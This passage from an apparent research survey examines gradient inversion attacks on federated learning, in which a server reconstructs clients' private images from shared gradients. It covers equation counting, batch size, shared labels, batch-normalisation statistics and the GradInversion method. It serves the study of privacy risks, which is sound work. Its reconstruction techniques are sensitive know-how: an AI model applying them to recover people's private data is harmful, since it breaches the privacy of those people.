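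Common image classifiers have biases in their last layer, so pairs of inputs that match exactly in this way should be rare in practice. Such pairs also offer little protection, because an attacker who recovers a dark copy can brighten it. Their existence still disproves the idea that a large enough model always makes its input identifiable. Cosine distance widens the ambiguity in this network, because every brighter or darker copy of the input has a gradient in the same direction and therefore matches perfectly.

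### Working backwards through the layers

*R-GAP* also describes an attack of the same name, short for "recursive gradient attack on privacy", which recovers a single input without a search. The attack starts from the label and the margin, trying both margins if two fit, to get the last layer's output and error signal. It then works backward, solving for each layer's input and using that as the output of the layer before, until it reaches the image.

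Each layer gives two sets of linear equations for its input. The first comes from the gradient. Every weight's gradient is a sum of input values multiplied by error signals that the attacker has already worked out, so there is one such gradient constraint per weight. The second comes from the forward pass. The attacker knows the layer's weights and has just recovered its output, so each output value gives a weight constraint. (A ReLU output of zero gives none, because the value before the ReLU could have been any negative number.)

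Weight constraints explain why convolutional layers leak more than their few gradient entries suggest. *R-CONV* (2024) notes that weight constraints outnumber gradient constraints in the first layers, where the outputs are large and there are few channels, and that the reverse is usually true deeper in the network.

A convolutional layer's outputs and weight gradients don't always provide enough equations to determine its input. A single 3×3 filter sliding over a 32×32 colour picture without padding has 27 weights and produces 900 outputs. That gives 927 equations for the picture's 3,072 values, which is 2,145 too few. Chen and Campbell computed the rank for such a layer and found it 2,146 short, because one equation follows from the others. An attacker could therefore add many different patterns to the picture without changing any of that layer's outputs or gradient entries. With six 4×4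 filters that move two pixels at a time, the count is 1,434 short and the rank is 1,470 short, because 36 equations are redundant.

A shortage of equations in a later layer may not matter if an earlier layer has more than it needs. Suppose a layer turns two numbers, $a$ and $b$, into three: $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. The next layer has three unknown inputs, but the attacker already knows that the third is the sum of the first two. *R-GAP* calls this kind of inherited equation a virtual constraint. With most activation functions these equations are nonlinear, so the layer-by-layer attack can't easily use them. Gradient matching uses them automatically, because its dummy image passes through the whole network.

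Zhu and Blaschko tested this difference by narrowing one layer of a six-layer network so that it depended on virtual constraints. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared error of the layer-by-layer attack rose from 0.010 to 1.4. The error of gradient matching rose only from 0.050 to 0.053.

### How well the count predicts recovery

The rank analysis index subtracts all three kinds of constraint from the number of unknowns at layer $i$:

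$$\text{index}_i = |x_i| - |W_i| - |z_i| - |V_i|$$

Here $|x_i|$ is the number of input values, $|W_i|$ the number of weights, $|z_i|$ the number of outputs and $|V_i|$ the estimated number of virtual constraints. A positive index means the layer has too few equations for full recovery. A network has the same index as its worst layer.

*R-GAP* compares this number with the results of gradient matching on five small networks, using CIFAR-10 images. People can barely see a difference between the reconstruction and the original when the error is around $10^{-4}$ or less.

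| Network | Index | What the count shows | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −484 | enough equations in every layer | 0.0000000042 |
| 2 | 405 | too few in a layer close to the image | 0.056 |
| 3 | 405 | too few in a layer close to the image | 0.063 |
| 4 | −208 | a middle layer is short, but virtual constraints cover it | 0.00027 |
| 5 | 316 | a middle layer is short even with virtual constraints | 0.013 |

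The sign of the index separates good reconstructions from poor ones in all five cases. Parameter count is not a reliable guide, since a larger network with far more gradient entries still produced a poor reconstruction when a layer near the image had too few equations. Extra equations in later layers can't recover information lost in an earlier one, so widening a network helps the attacker only if it adds equations where there are too few.

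Zhu and Blaschko then tried to use the index for defence. A residual network such as ResNet-18 has skip connections, which add a block's input directly to its output. An attacker who knows the features inside the block can subtract their contribution from the output to get the block's input, without solving any more equations. According to the index, the third block of a narrow ResNet-18 was critical. Cutting its skip connection nearly tripled the mean squared error of the attack by Geiping and colleagues (a loss of almost 5 dB in PSNR) and made the results less stable. Cutting the connection of the eighth block, which leaves the index unchanged, made no noticeable difference. Both altered networks classified images at least as accurately as the original.

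In the same experiment on ResNet-101, all three versions of the network had an index of about −14,000, which should mean that full recovery is possible. The attack failed on all of them, with errors of 0.96 for the original, 1.8 with the third block's connection cut and 1.3 with the first block's cut. A negative index therefore does not guarantee success, and *R-GAP* itself presents the index as an upper bound on the risk. These results also slightly weaken the evidence from ResNet-18. If cutting a connection can raise the error without changing the index, some of the effect on ResNet-18 may come from a harder search rather than from missing equations.

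Chen and Campbell doubt that virtual constraints are useful. They argue that these equations become redundant if the attacker solves all layers together, and adding the constraints to their own objective barely improved the results. Their alternative index omits virtual constraints, uses the rank instead of the number of equations, and gives more weight to shortages near the image. A score of 0 means no shortage, and lower scores should mean a safer network. They acknowledge that the score was only roughly related to image quality across eight small networks.

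The cosine attack had its lowest error on Chen and Campbell's safest network by this measure, which scored −6,211. Virtual constraints can explain this exception. The network's second layer is 9,316 equations short, but its first layer expands 3,072 pixel values into 12,544 features, which gives 9,472 virtual constraints. When these constraints are included, three of the eight networks have enough equations at every layer. Chen and Campbell report cosine-attack errors of 0.22 to 0.23 for those three and 0.33 to 0.51 for the other five. This is weak evidence for including virtual constraints in a layer-by-layer count, because they used only two images per network. Even an error of 0.22 is a poor reconstruction, whereas *R-GAP*'s attack recovered the images exactly on two of those three networks.

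### Losing track of position

Each weight's gradient in a convolutional layer is a sum over all positions, so shifting the whole image sideways only changes the order of the terms. A network can therefore provide many equations without giving any information about where objects are in the image.

A convolutional network can produce exactly the same gradient for an image and every wrapped-around shift of it. This happens when the network uses circular padding, which joins the left edge to the right and the top to the bottom, its layers never skip positions, and it averages over all positions before its last layer. A 32×32 image has 1,024 such versions, including the original. Most networks pad the image with zeros instead, so a filter near the border gets a different result from one in the middle, which normally prevents an exact match.

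Geiping and colleagues compared two similar convolutional networks, one with zero padding and one with circular padding. The attack produced a fairly good reconstruction with zero padding, but with circular padding it returned the object in separate pieces, and the object's original location was impossible to determine. They conclude that ordinary zero padding is a privacy risk. They also think that data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of each image, explains why trained networks with normal padding lose some location information.

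Vision transformers have a similar weakness that an attacker can exploit. They cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a vector, and use the same weights for every patch in the layers that follow. The network also adds a position embedding, a separate vector for each location, to keep track of the patches' order. If training adjusts these embeddings, the client sends their gradients too. *APRIL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proved that the gradient of a position embedding equals the derivative of the loss with respect to the vector at that location. The attacker therefore gets a separate error signal for every patch, whereas other weights give only sums over patches. In some designs, this is enough to compute the image directly.

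Lu and colleagues then withheld the position gradients. The attack still found inputs whose gradients matched closely, but the images were meaningless. They compare these images to twin data, though their experiments do not prove that the gradients are identical.

The loss of information had little to do with the number of entries removed. For handwritten digits, leaving out the position embeddings' gradients reduced the full gradient from 7,123,210 entries to 7,116,682, a drop of less than 0.1%. As a check, Lu and colleagues kept the position gradients and left out those of an entire encoder layer. This removed about 90 times as many entries, but the meaningless images did not appear.

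The same problem affects newer ways of training, such as fine-tuning transformers with frozen position embeddings. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, different random starts led to differently jumbled patches, all with nearly the same gradient. Restricting the search to the output of an image generator did not remove the problem. When the server added trainable position embeddings to the layers, the PSNR of the generator-based attack on single CIFAR-10 images rose from 15.77 to 25.91 dB. One attack that optimises pixels directly gained only 1.59 dB and another lost 0.72 dB, so missing position information was not the only obstacle. A server that can add these embeddings also has more power than one that must attack the existing architecture.

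### When gradients vanish

Different inputs can also share a gradient because the model already fits them. With the squared error, any example the model predicts perfectly has a gradient of zero. The hinge loss, another loss for two-class problems, is zero for every margin above 1, so its gradient is zero there too. The server cannot use the gradients of these examples to distinguish them.

The logistic and cross-entropy losses never reach zero in exact arithmetic. At a margin of 10, the slope of the logistic loss is about −0.000045, so the gradient is tiny but still depends on the input. Geiping and colleagues attribute the lack of true zeros in trained networks to random batches, data augmentation and limited training time.

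Recovery can still get worse when no equations are lost. Chen and Campbell trained two of their four-layer networks, which left the rank at every layer unchanged, but the error of the cosine attack rose from 0.43 to 0.80 on one and from 0.22 to 0.74 on the other. They had expected this because a trained model tends to produce smaller and less varied gradients. Smaller gradients alone can't explain the increase, because the cosine distance ignores overall size.

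### Inputs that are almost indistinguishable

The rank treats an equation that barely depends on a pixel the same as one that depends on it strongly. Suppose the gradient changes by 1 when one pixel goes from black to white, but by only 0.001 when a second pixel does. If the gradient is exact, both pixels are identifiable. If it carries an error of 0.001, the first pixel can still be recovered to within a thousandth of its range, but the second could be anything from black to white.

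Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions*, turned this into a general formula. They assume a perfect attacker and a unique solution, then ask how far that solution moves when a small error $\delta$ changes the gradient. With $J$ as before, the shift in the image is approximately

$$(J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top \delta$$

The singular values $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of $J$ measure how strongly the gradient responds to $n$ independent patterns of change in the image. If every gradient entry has independent random noise with standard deviation $\tau$, the expected squared error of the reconstruction is about

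$$\tau^2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{s_i^2}$$

A single small singular value can dominate the sum. In the two-pixel example, the values are 1 and 0.001, and the second contributes a million times as much as the first. Zhang and colleagues report that deep networks often have many singular values far below the largest. They tested a simpler lower bound against real attacks on ResNet-18 with handwritten digits, and it approximated the measured error well. Because $J$ depends on the image, the same amount of noise protects some clients' images better than others. The formula applies only to small errors, so it can't show whether a very different image would produce the same update.

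Two networks with the same number of equations can therefore differ greatly in how much they amplify errors. In *R-GAP*, for example, Zhu and Blaschko replaced LeNet's sigmoid units with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of removing them. The condition number of the first layer's equations, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, fell from about 18,000 to 1,200. The error of the layer-by-layer attack fell from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the error of gradient matching rose from 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.2 × 10⁻², so better-conditioned equations don't necessarily make the search easier.

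Valadi and colleagues argue that near-equal gradients are a fundamental barrier, because deeper models, larger images and larger batches leave so many inputs with similar gradients that no optimiser can find the right one. However, similar gradients still differ, and their own attack on an object detector recovered some structure after they switched from single to double precision. In that case at least, part of the barrier came from the limited precision of the attacker's calculations.

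Rounding can make different inputs produce the same update, and an attacker can't recover the lost precision. Suppose a client trains in single precision and sends its new weights instead of a gradient. Near 0.1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about $7 \times 10^{-9}$ apart, so a step smaller than half that gap leaves the weight unchanged. At a learning rate of 0.01, this erases any gradient entry smaller than about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ for such a weight. If the gradients of two inputs differ only in entries that rounding erases, the server receives the same weights for both.

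## Why does a larger batch make recovery harder?

Clients usually compute a gradient from a batch of B examples. The attacker then has to recover B inputs from an average that has no more entries than the gradient of one input, so a larger batch adds unknowns but no equations. *ARES* attributes the poor results on larger batches to entanglement, in which the examples' contributions mix in the update and make the search more complex. Averaging hides differences between the examples, and putting the same examples in a different order gives another solution. In many networks, batch normalisation also makes each example's gradient depend on the rest of the batch.

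### More unknowns, no more equations

The counting rule for a single input extends to a batch. With $d$ values and a label per example and $M$ parameters in the model, Wang and colleagues state that the attacker can identify the whole batch only if

$$B(d+1) \le M$$

The network with 1,663,370 parameters meets this condition for up to 2,118 grey images at 28×28. ResNet-18 with 1,000 output classes has about 11.7 million parameters, enough for 77 colour images at 224×224 or more than 3,600 at 32×32.

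Attacks perform much worse long before a batch of small images reaches that limit. As with a single input, having enough equations doesn't guarantee recovery.

The attack with 32 dummy images for a batch of 16 showed that more unknowns don't always make the search harder. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* found more generally that moderately overestimating the batch size tends to preserve or improve the results, so an attacker doesn't need to know B exactly.

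### What the average hides

A model with one linear neuron shows how averaging can lose information. Suppose its weights are (1, 0), its bias and target are both 0, and the loss is half the squared error. For an input $(x_1, x_2)$, the output is $x_1$, which is also the error signal. The weight gradient is therefore $x_1$ times the input, and the bias gradient is $x_1$.

| Batch | Separate weight gradients | Average weight gradient | Average bias gradient |
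|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (1, 0) | (1, 2) and (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

The two batches produce the same update, and so does every batch of the form (1, 1 + t) and (1, 1 − t). If the inputs were pictures, making a pixel brighter in one and equally darker in the other would leave the update unchanged. The attacker could recover each input from its own gradient by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient, so the ambiguity comes entirely from the averaging.

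This model has three gradient entries for four unknowns, so it fails the counting test. Suppose we add a second output neuron with weights (0, 1), bias 0 and target 0. Its error signal is $x_2$, so its weight gradient includes the average of $x_2^2$, which is $1 + t^2$ for the pairs above. The batch (1, 2) and (1, 0) gives 2, so t must be 1 or −1. Both values describe the same two inputs in a different order. A second neuron with weights (2, 0) would add no information, because its gradient is always twice the first neuron's.

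With three examples, the two neurons provide six gradient entries for six unknowns, but the average of $x_1 x_2$ appears twice. If the three inputs form an equilateral triangle, the attacker can rotate the triangle about its centre without changing any entry. More linear neurons with the same target for every example would not help, since their gradients would only be combinations of the same averages.

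The gradient of a linear network with a single output reveals even less. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* that with the squared error this gradient gives only a sum of the inputs, so an attacker cannot separate two or more examples without prior knowledge.

Unlike linear neurons, nonlinear ones can separate the examples in a batch. A ReLU neuron contributes to the gradient only for the inputs that switch it on, so different neurons average over different parts of the batch. If only one example switches on a neuron in the first layer, the attacker can recover that example by division. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for wide networks with random weights also depends on a nonlinear activation to separate the batch. Large batches aren't necessarily safe in trained networks either. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling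 in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that uses formulas instead of a search. A passive attacker using it recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Many orders, one gradient

The update is an average over the examples in the batch, so it does not depend on their order. If the attacker optimises the labels along with the images, every ordering of the image-label pairs matches the update equally well. A batch of B examples has B! orderings, which is 24 for four examples and 40,320 for eight.

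If the attacker has already recovered the labels and assigned one to each dummy image, only images with the same label can trade places. Four images with four different labels have one possible order, and four with the same label have 24. The number of possible orders is the product of the factorials of the class sizes. A batch of 64 images from ten classes has at least about $9 \times 10^{31}$ equivalent orders, even if the classes are as evenly filled as possible.

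These solutions are all equally good for the attacker, who wants the pictures and doesn't care about their order. Liu and colleagues therefore measure the error only after finding the best matching between the reconstructions and the originals. Recovery is harder because the search may start between two solutions.

In the model with two neurons, the solutions are t = 1 and t = −1. Along the line that connects them, the squared distance between the dummy gradient and the real one is

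$$(t^2 - 1)^2$$

This is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, where both dummy inputs are (1, 1), the average of the real ones. The slope along the line is −1.5 at t = 0.5 but only −0.04 at t = 0.01, so dummy inputs that start near the middle move apart very slowly. If they start at exactly t = 0, they never move apart, because identical dummy inputs with the same label always receive the same adjustment.

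Random noise makes an exact tie unlikely, but because an image has thousands of pixels, one dummy image may drift towards the first original in some places and the second in others, and end up as a blend of the two.

Zhu and colleagues suspected that the number of possible image orderings made it hard to choose an update direction, so they updated one dummy image at a time. This also makes identical dummy images differ, because only one of them changes at each step.

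With this change, Zhu and colleagues report the following iteration counts for CIFAR images on ResNet-20. The last column shows each count divided by the batch size.

| Batch size | Iterations | Iterations per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 270 |
| 2 | 602 | 301 |
| 4 | 1,173 | 293 |
| 8 | 2,711 | 339 |

The total number of iterations increases tenfold when the batch grows from one image to eight. If each iteration adjusts one image, as the paper's formula indicates, each image needs only about a quarter more adjustments. Most of the extra iterations therefore come from having more images to adjust. The reconstructions had more stray pixels than those of single images but stayed very close to the originals. However, the networks were untrained, and the results don't show whether the same holds for batches of 32 or 64 images.

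### How batch normalisation links the examples

With batch normalisation, unlike in the cases so far, each example's contribution to the average gradient depends on the rest of the batch. For each channel, batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift.

Suppose three examples produce the values 0, 3 and 3 in one channel. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the normalised values are −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71. If the third value changes from 3 to 9, the normalised values become −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34. The second example has not changed, but its normalised value is now negative, and a ReLU immediately after the normalisation would set it to zero.

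The client's gradient is then no longer the average of the gradients each example would produce alone. An error in one dummy image changes the contributions of all the others, even the correct ones, so the attacker can't check images separately and has to get the whole batch right together.

This happens only when the client normalises with the statistics of its own batch. If it uses averages stored in the model, each example is processed independently. The stored averages can also help the attacker. *GUIDE* (2025) describes an earlier attack that adjusts the dummy images until their activations match these averages.

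Guo et al. and Geiping et al. both attacked networks with batch normalisation, but neither group varied it separately from the batch size, so their experiments don't show how much of the decline comes from this coupling.

### How quickly the results decline

Guo and colleagues tested how batch size affects recovery, using 64 images from each of several datasets. They ran the cosine attack against ResNet-18 for 24,000 iterations. The table gives their results for the untrained network. The CIFAR images are 32×32 pixels and the ImageNet images are 224×224.

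| Dataset | Batch size | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 22.03 | 0.741 | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 12.59 | 0.356 | 0.163 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 12.47 | 0.299 | 0.211 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 21.39 | 0.745 | 0.057 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 16.72 | 0.579 | 0.117 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64 | 14.99 | 0.513 | 0.122 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 15.75 | 0.398 | 0.593 |
| ImageNet | 32 | 12.32 | 0.314 | 0.701 |
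| ImageNet | 64 | 12.17 | 0.309 | 0.720 |

The CIFAR-100 results show that larger batches are harder to recover even when the images can't be reordered. All 64 images had different labels, and the attacker knew the labels, so only one order was possible. PSNR still fell by 6.4 dB between a batch of one and a batch of 64, which means the squared error more than quadrupled.

Geiping and colleagues found a similar decline using a smaller batch. On an untrained convolutional network with five local training steps, PSNR averaged 25.05 dB for one image and 16.58 dB for eight. They had excluded repeated labels from each batch to avoid ambiguity about the order of the images.

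Larger images also made recovery harder. Guo and colleagues resized the ImageNet pictures and found that doubling the resolution hurt the attack more than doubling the batch size. But doubling the height and width quadruples the number of unknown pixels, while doubling the batch size only doubles it.

A fairer comparison is between one 224×224 image and 49 images at 32×32, which have the same number of pixels. The single ImageNet picture scored 15.75 dB, between the CIFAR-100 results for batches of 32 and 64. This is only weak evidence that the total number of unknown pixels matters, because the pictures came from different datasets, the attack weighted total variation differently for each, and LPIPS was far worse for the ImageNet picture.

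The choice of network can hinder recovery more than batch size does. On CIFAR-100, the attack did worse on a single image with ResNet-50 than on 64 images with ResNet-18, even though ResNet-50's roughly twice as many parameters gave the attacker more equations and the single image left fewer unknowns. Guo and colleagues attribute the worse result to more local minima in complicated networks.

Reconstruction quality also varies widely between images in the same batch, which the averages don't show. Geiping and colleagues attacked the averaged gradient of 100 CIFAR-100 images on a wide 32-layer ResNet. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but several were not, and the paper shows the five clearest. They had expected averaging to distort all the images about equally. They describe success for each image as "semi-random", depending on the starting point.

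If one run recovers an image and another run on the same update fails from a different start, the second run failed even though the update contained enough information to recover the image. The experiment doesn't show how many of the 100 images this applies to, since some may have been unrecoverable from any start.

Some examples may also leak more because their gradients are larger and make up more of the average. In an active attack called Fishing, the server exploits this by making the model less confident about a chosen class, which increases the gradients of examples from that class until one of them dominates the average. Guo and colleagues found that the batch size then made no difference to the results. An honest-but-curious server can't change the model this way, but the attack shows that averaging hides an example only if the other examples' gradients are large enough to obscure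 it.

### When images share a label

At a batch size of 32, PSNR was about 4 dB lower on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, although the images were the same size. Guo and colleagues suspected that repeated labels were the cause. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so at least four images in a batch of 32 must share a label.

They tested this with batches of four CIFAR-10 images, varying how many shared a label. They also measured the cosine similarity between the gradient of one image and the gradient of its batch. The second column gives the number of equivalent orders of the images when the attacker knows the labels.

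| Images sharing a label | Equivalent orders | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 22.03 | 0.741 | 0.056 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 2 | 19.95 | 0.626 | 0.073 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 6 | 18.36 | 0.559 | 0.090 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 24 | 14.03 | 0.414 | 0.182 | 0.95 |

PSNR fell from 22.03 to 14.03 dB as all four images came to share a label. The 22.03 dB figure needs some caution because all three scores in its row are identical to those the same paper gives for CIFAR-10 images attacked one at a time. One of the two sets may be a copying error, in which case part of the drop from 22.03 to 19.95 dB could come from the batch size. The further drop to 14.03 dB doesn't depend on that row.

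The cosine similarities help explain the decline. When all four images shared a label, each image's gradient had a cosine similarity of between 0.945 and 0.972 to the batch gradient. A dummy batch made of four copies of any one of them would have a cosine distance of only about 0.03 to 0.05, so the attacker could get very close to the observed gradient while missing three of the four images. With four different labels, copies of the one image measured would have a distance of 1.03, which is a much worse value of the objective.

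Part of this similarity comes from the last layer. Suppose an untrained classifier gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. Each image then adds −0.9 times its features to the gradient row for its own class and 0.1 times its features to every other row. If all four images share a label, every row is a multiple of the same sum of features, so the last layer's gradient contains no information about how the images differ.

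The result changes when the four images have different labels. Each image has a factor of −0.9 in the row for its own label, where the other three have 0.1. These four rows are independent equations, so the attacker can solve them for the four sets of features. The separation is even clearer when there are many more classes than examples. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) notes that most rows then depend mainly on a single example.

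When images in a batch share a label, wrong reconstructions match the gradient better and more orders of the images are equivalent. Both effects occurred together in this experiment, so we can't tell which hindered recovery more. Sharing a label doesn't make the whole gradient ambiguous, because the earlier layers still respond differently to different images.

### Does the square-root bound explain the decline?

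Guo and colleagues also offer a theorem. They say it proves that the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the batch size and resolution. After $I$ iterations, the bound is

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x^* \rVert \le \left(1 - \frac{\mu}{\mu + L}\right)^{I} \lVert \hat{x}_0 - x^* \rVert + \frac{\sqrt{2BCHW(\mu + L)}}{\mu}\,\kappa$$

Here $x^*$ is the private batch, $\hat{x}_0$ the starting guess and $\hat{x}$ the result. $C$, $H$ and $W$ are the number of colour channels, the height and the width, so $BCHW$ is the number of pixel values in the batch. The curvature of the objective must lie between $\mu$ and $L$, and $\kappa$ limits how far the slope of the objective for one update can differ from the average slope over several training rounds.

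The first term shrinks as the search continues, but the second remains. Quadrupling the batch size doubles the second term, as does doubling both the height and width of the images.

The theorem assumes that the objective is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere and has only one lowest point. Halfway between any two points, its value must be below the average of its values at those points. Reordering a batch is enough to violate this assumption. If two different images $a$ and $b$ share a label, the batches $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$ both match the gradient perfectly and have a distance of 0. The point halfway between them is a batch with two copies of the average image, and its distance would have to be less than 0, which is impossible. In the model with two neurons, the distance at this halfway point is 1.

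Total variation doesn't solve this problem, because it also gives both orders the same value. Different labels remove the reordering but don't make the objective convex. Even the one-weight model with a single input has two solutions, at 0.5 and −0.5. The bound can therefore hold at most in a neighbourhood of one solution, and only if the search starts inside it, which an attack that starts from random noise can't guarantee.

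The square root also comes from an unnecessary step in the proof. By definition, $\kappa$ already bounds the length of the vector of slope differences. The proof replaces this length with the sum of the absolute values of the entries, then bounds that sum by $\sqrt{BCHW}\,\kappa$. This sum can be larger than the length. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, but its entries add up to 7. Keeping the length gives a tighter bound that doesn't contain the batch size or resolution. They could still affect $\kappa$, but the theorem doesn't establish how.

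Even if the bound held as written, it wouldn't explain the fall in PSNR. The error on the left is the square root of the summed squared errors of every pixel in the batch, so it is ten times as large for 100 images as for one, even if each image is reconstructed equally well. PSNR uses the average squared error per pixel, which would stay the same. We would therefore expect the error to grow with the square root of $BCHW$ even if larger batches did not make the images any worse.

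Liu and colleagues give a bound that does measure the error per example. It applies to a particular algebraic attack on two-layer networks with random weights, $m$ hidden neurons and inputs of $d$ values. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

Under this bound, doubling the batch requires four times as many neurons to guarantee the same quality. But the bound is an upper limit on one attack's error, and a better attack might not need the extra neurons. Liu and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error of every attack when the gradient contains random noise of size $\sigma$. This limit is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$ and doesn't depend on the batch size. For these networks, at least, the two limits don't establish whether recovery has to get worse as the batch grows.

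## How much do priors and extra statistics help?

When the gradient doesn't determine the input uniquely, attackers try to narrow the options by adding a prior, usually a penalty on unlikely-looking inputs. If several inputs match the gradient equally well, the attack favours the one with the lowest penalty, which may not be the one the client used.

For the single linear neuron from the previous section, every batch of the form (1, 1 + t) and (1, 1 − t) produces the same update. Suppose the two values in each input are neighbouring pixels and the attacker penalises their squared difference. The penalty for the batch is $2t^2$, which is smallest at t = 0, so the attack returns two copies of (1, 1). If the client's batch was (1, 2) and (1, 0), both reconstructed images are wrong, even though they are smooth and match the update exactly.

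A prior can also pull the search away from the right answer when the gradient does determine it. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have true values of 0.2 and 0.8, and the attack minimises their summed squared error, which stands in for the gradient distance, plus a penalty of 0.1 times their squared difference. The true values score 0.036, but 0.25 and 0.75 score 0.030, so the attack prefers a picture with slightly less contrast. *Generative Gradient Inversion via Over-Parameterized Networks in Federated Learning* states that, for some networks and weights on the total variation penalty, fake images score better than the real ones.

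Total variation is a weak prior, and it barely changed the result when Geiping and colleagues attacked a trained ResNet-18. Stronger priors rule out more candidate images, but the attacker needs more outside knowledge to use them.

### Statistics from the client's batch

In a network with batch normalisation, the attacker can compare the activations of the dummy batch with a set of reference values. For each normalisation layer $l$, the penalty compares the mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ of every channel:

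$$R_{\mathrm{BN}}(x') = \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(x') - \mu_l^{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert + \sum_l \lVert \sigma_l^2(x') - \sigma_l^{2,\mathrm{ref}} \rVert$$

Some federated systems have clients send the exact statistics of their current batch with the gradient. These statistics describe the private images, so they are a second leak rather than an assumption made by the attacker. Valadi and colleagues show that a server can sometimes calculate them from the running averages a client shares. Without the batch statistics, the attacker has to use the averages stored in the model, which describe the whole training set.

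The exact statistics help because they directly describe the features of this batch at every depth. For ResNet-50, they add only 53,120 numbers to a gradient with about 25.6 million entries, so their value can't come from the number of equations. Normalising the dummy images with them also removes the coupling between examples.

### GradInversion

In 2021, Yin and colleagues combined these statistics with several other priors in an attack called GradInversion, described in *See through Gradients*. Earlier attacks had recovered single ImageNet pictures at best. GradInversion targeted batches of 8 to 48 at 224×224 pixels, on a trained ResNet-50. Its objective is

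$$\alpha_G \sum_l \lVert g_l(x', y) - g_l \rVert + \alpha_{\mathrm{TV}}\,\mathrm{TV}(x') + \alpha_2 \lVert x' \rVert + \alpha_{\mathrm{BN}} R_{\mathrm{BN}}(x') + \alpha_{\mathrm{group}} \lVert x' - \bar{x} \rVert$$

The first term is the distance between the gradients at each layer. The next three penalise rough images, large pixel values and the wrong batch statistics. The last, called group consistency, uses agreement between reconstructions from several starts.

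Yin and colleagues noticed that runs from different random starts produced similar objects in slightly different places, so they ran eight starts together and penalised each for differing from a shared consensus image $\bar{x}$. For the first 5,000 iterations, the consensus was the plain average of the eight candidates. After that, the attack aligned the candidates with one another before averaging them, and repeated this every 100 iterations. The full attack ran for 20,000 iterations, so a batch of eight images with eight starts took 1.28 million image-level double backward passes.

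On a batch of eight, gradient matching alone reached a PSNR of 10.75 dB and an LPIPS of 0.919, and features leaked from one image into another. Adding the smoothness, pixel-size and batch-statistics penalties improved this to 12.06 dB and 0.655. Then using a plain average of the candidates as the consensus gave 12.26 dB and 0.578, and aligning the candidates gave 12.93 dB and 0.484.

The gradient distance also fell at every step, from 4.19 to 2.69. It would have stayed the same if the priors had only chosen among equally good matches, so they also helped the search find better ones. But the private batch has a distance of zero, and even the best run ended well above that.

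The next table compares GradInversion with other methods on batches of eight. DeepInversion, an earlier method, generates images from a trained classifier using only the labels and the stored averages.

| Method | Uses the client's gradient | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | no | 9.96 | 1.351 |
| DeepInversion | no | 10.13 | 0.728 |
| Geiping and colleagues | yes | 11.70 | 0.749 |
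| GradInversion, stored averages | yes | 11.24 | 0.633 |
| GradInversion, exact statistics | yes | 12.93 | 0.484 |

DeepInversion has a slightly better LPIPS than the cosine attack, although its pictures have little visible connection to the private batch, so pictures can score well by looking natural. Replacing the stored averages with exact statistics improved GradInversion's LPIPS by 0.149, more than the 0.095 gap between the stored-averages version and DeepInversion. These figures don't support Jeon and colleagues' description of the gains from the two kinds of statistics as comparable.

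To measure whether a reconstruction revealed a particular image, Yin and colleagues searched the dataset for the image closest to the reconstruction in a network's feature space and counted how often this was the original. At a batch size of 48, it was the original about 28% of the time. Guessing from the label alone would succeed about 2% of the time, because ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class. The attack clearly extracted more than the class, but 28% is far below the abstract's claim that "all the individual images can be recovered with high fidelity". The rate nearly doubled for batches of the images with the largest gradient in each class.

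GradInversion first recovers the labels by taking the B classes whose last-layer gradient rows have the most negative entries. In tests that excluded repeated labels, this found 99.5% of labels in batches of eight validation images and 98.1% in batches of 96. The method can't handle repeats. With 1,000 equally likely classes, about 3% of random batches of eight contain a repeat, compared with about 68% of batches of 48. Repeats would also interfere with the consensus image, because different starts can put two images with the same label in opposite slots, and averaging the starts would then blend them.

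Reconstruction quality also depended on the network. The main results used a ResNet-50 that had learned its features through self-supervised training. PSNR fell to 11.77 dB on a conventionally trained ResNet-50 and 10.73 dB on a ResNet-18. Guo and colleagues found the reverse with the cosine attack, which did worse on ResNet-50. One possible reason is that penalties on internal features work better when those features describe images well.

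### Results without the extra information

Huang and colleagues found that the published code for the cosine attack also gives the attacker the exact batch statistics, so the ResNet results of Geiping and colleagues may overstate what the gradient alone reveals. Huang and colleagues reran the attack with and without the statistics on 16 CIFAR-10 images and one ImageNet image. They could not test GradInversion itself because its code was not available.

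Their first replacement normalised the dummy images with averages over the whole training set, and the reconstructions were poor. The client normalises its images differently, so even the true images would not reproduce the observed gradient. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) similarly attributes poor solutions to errors that accumulate in the estimated statistics during the search.

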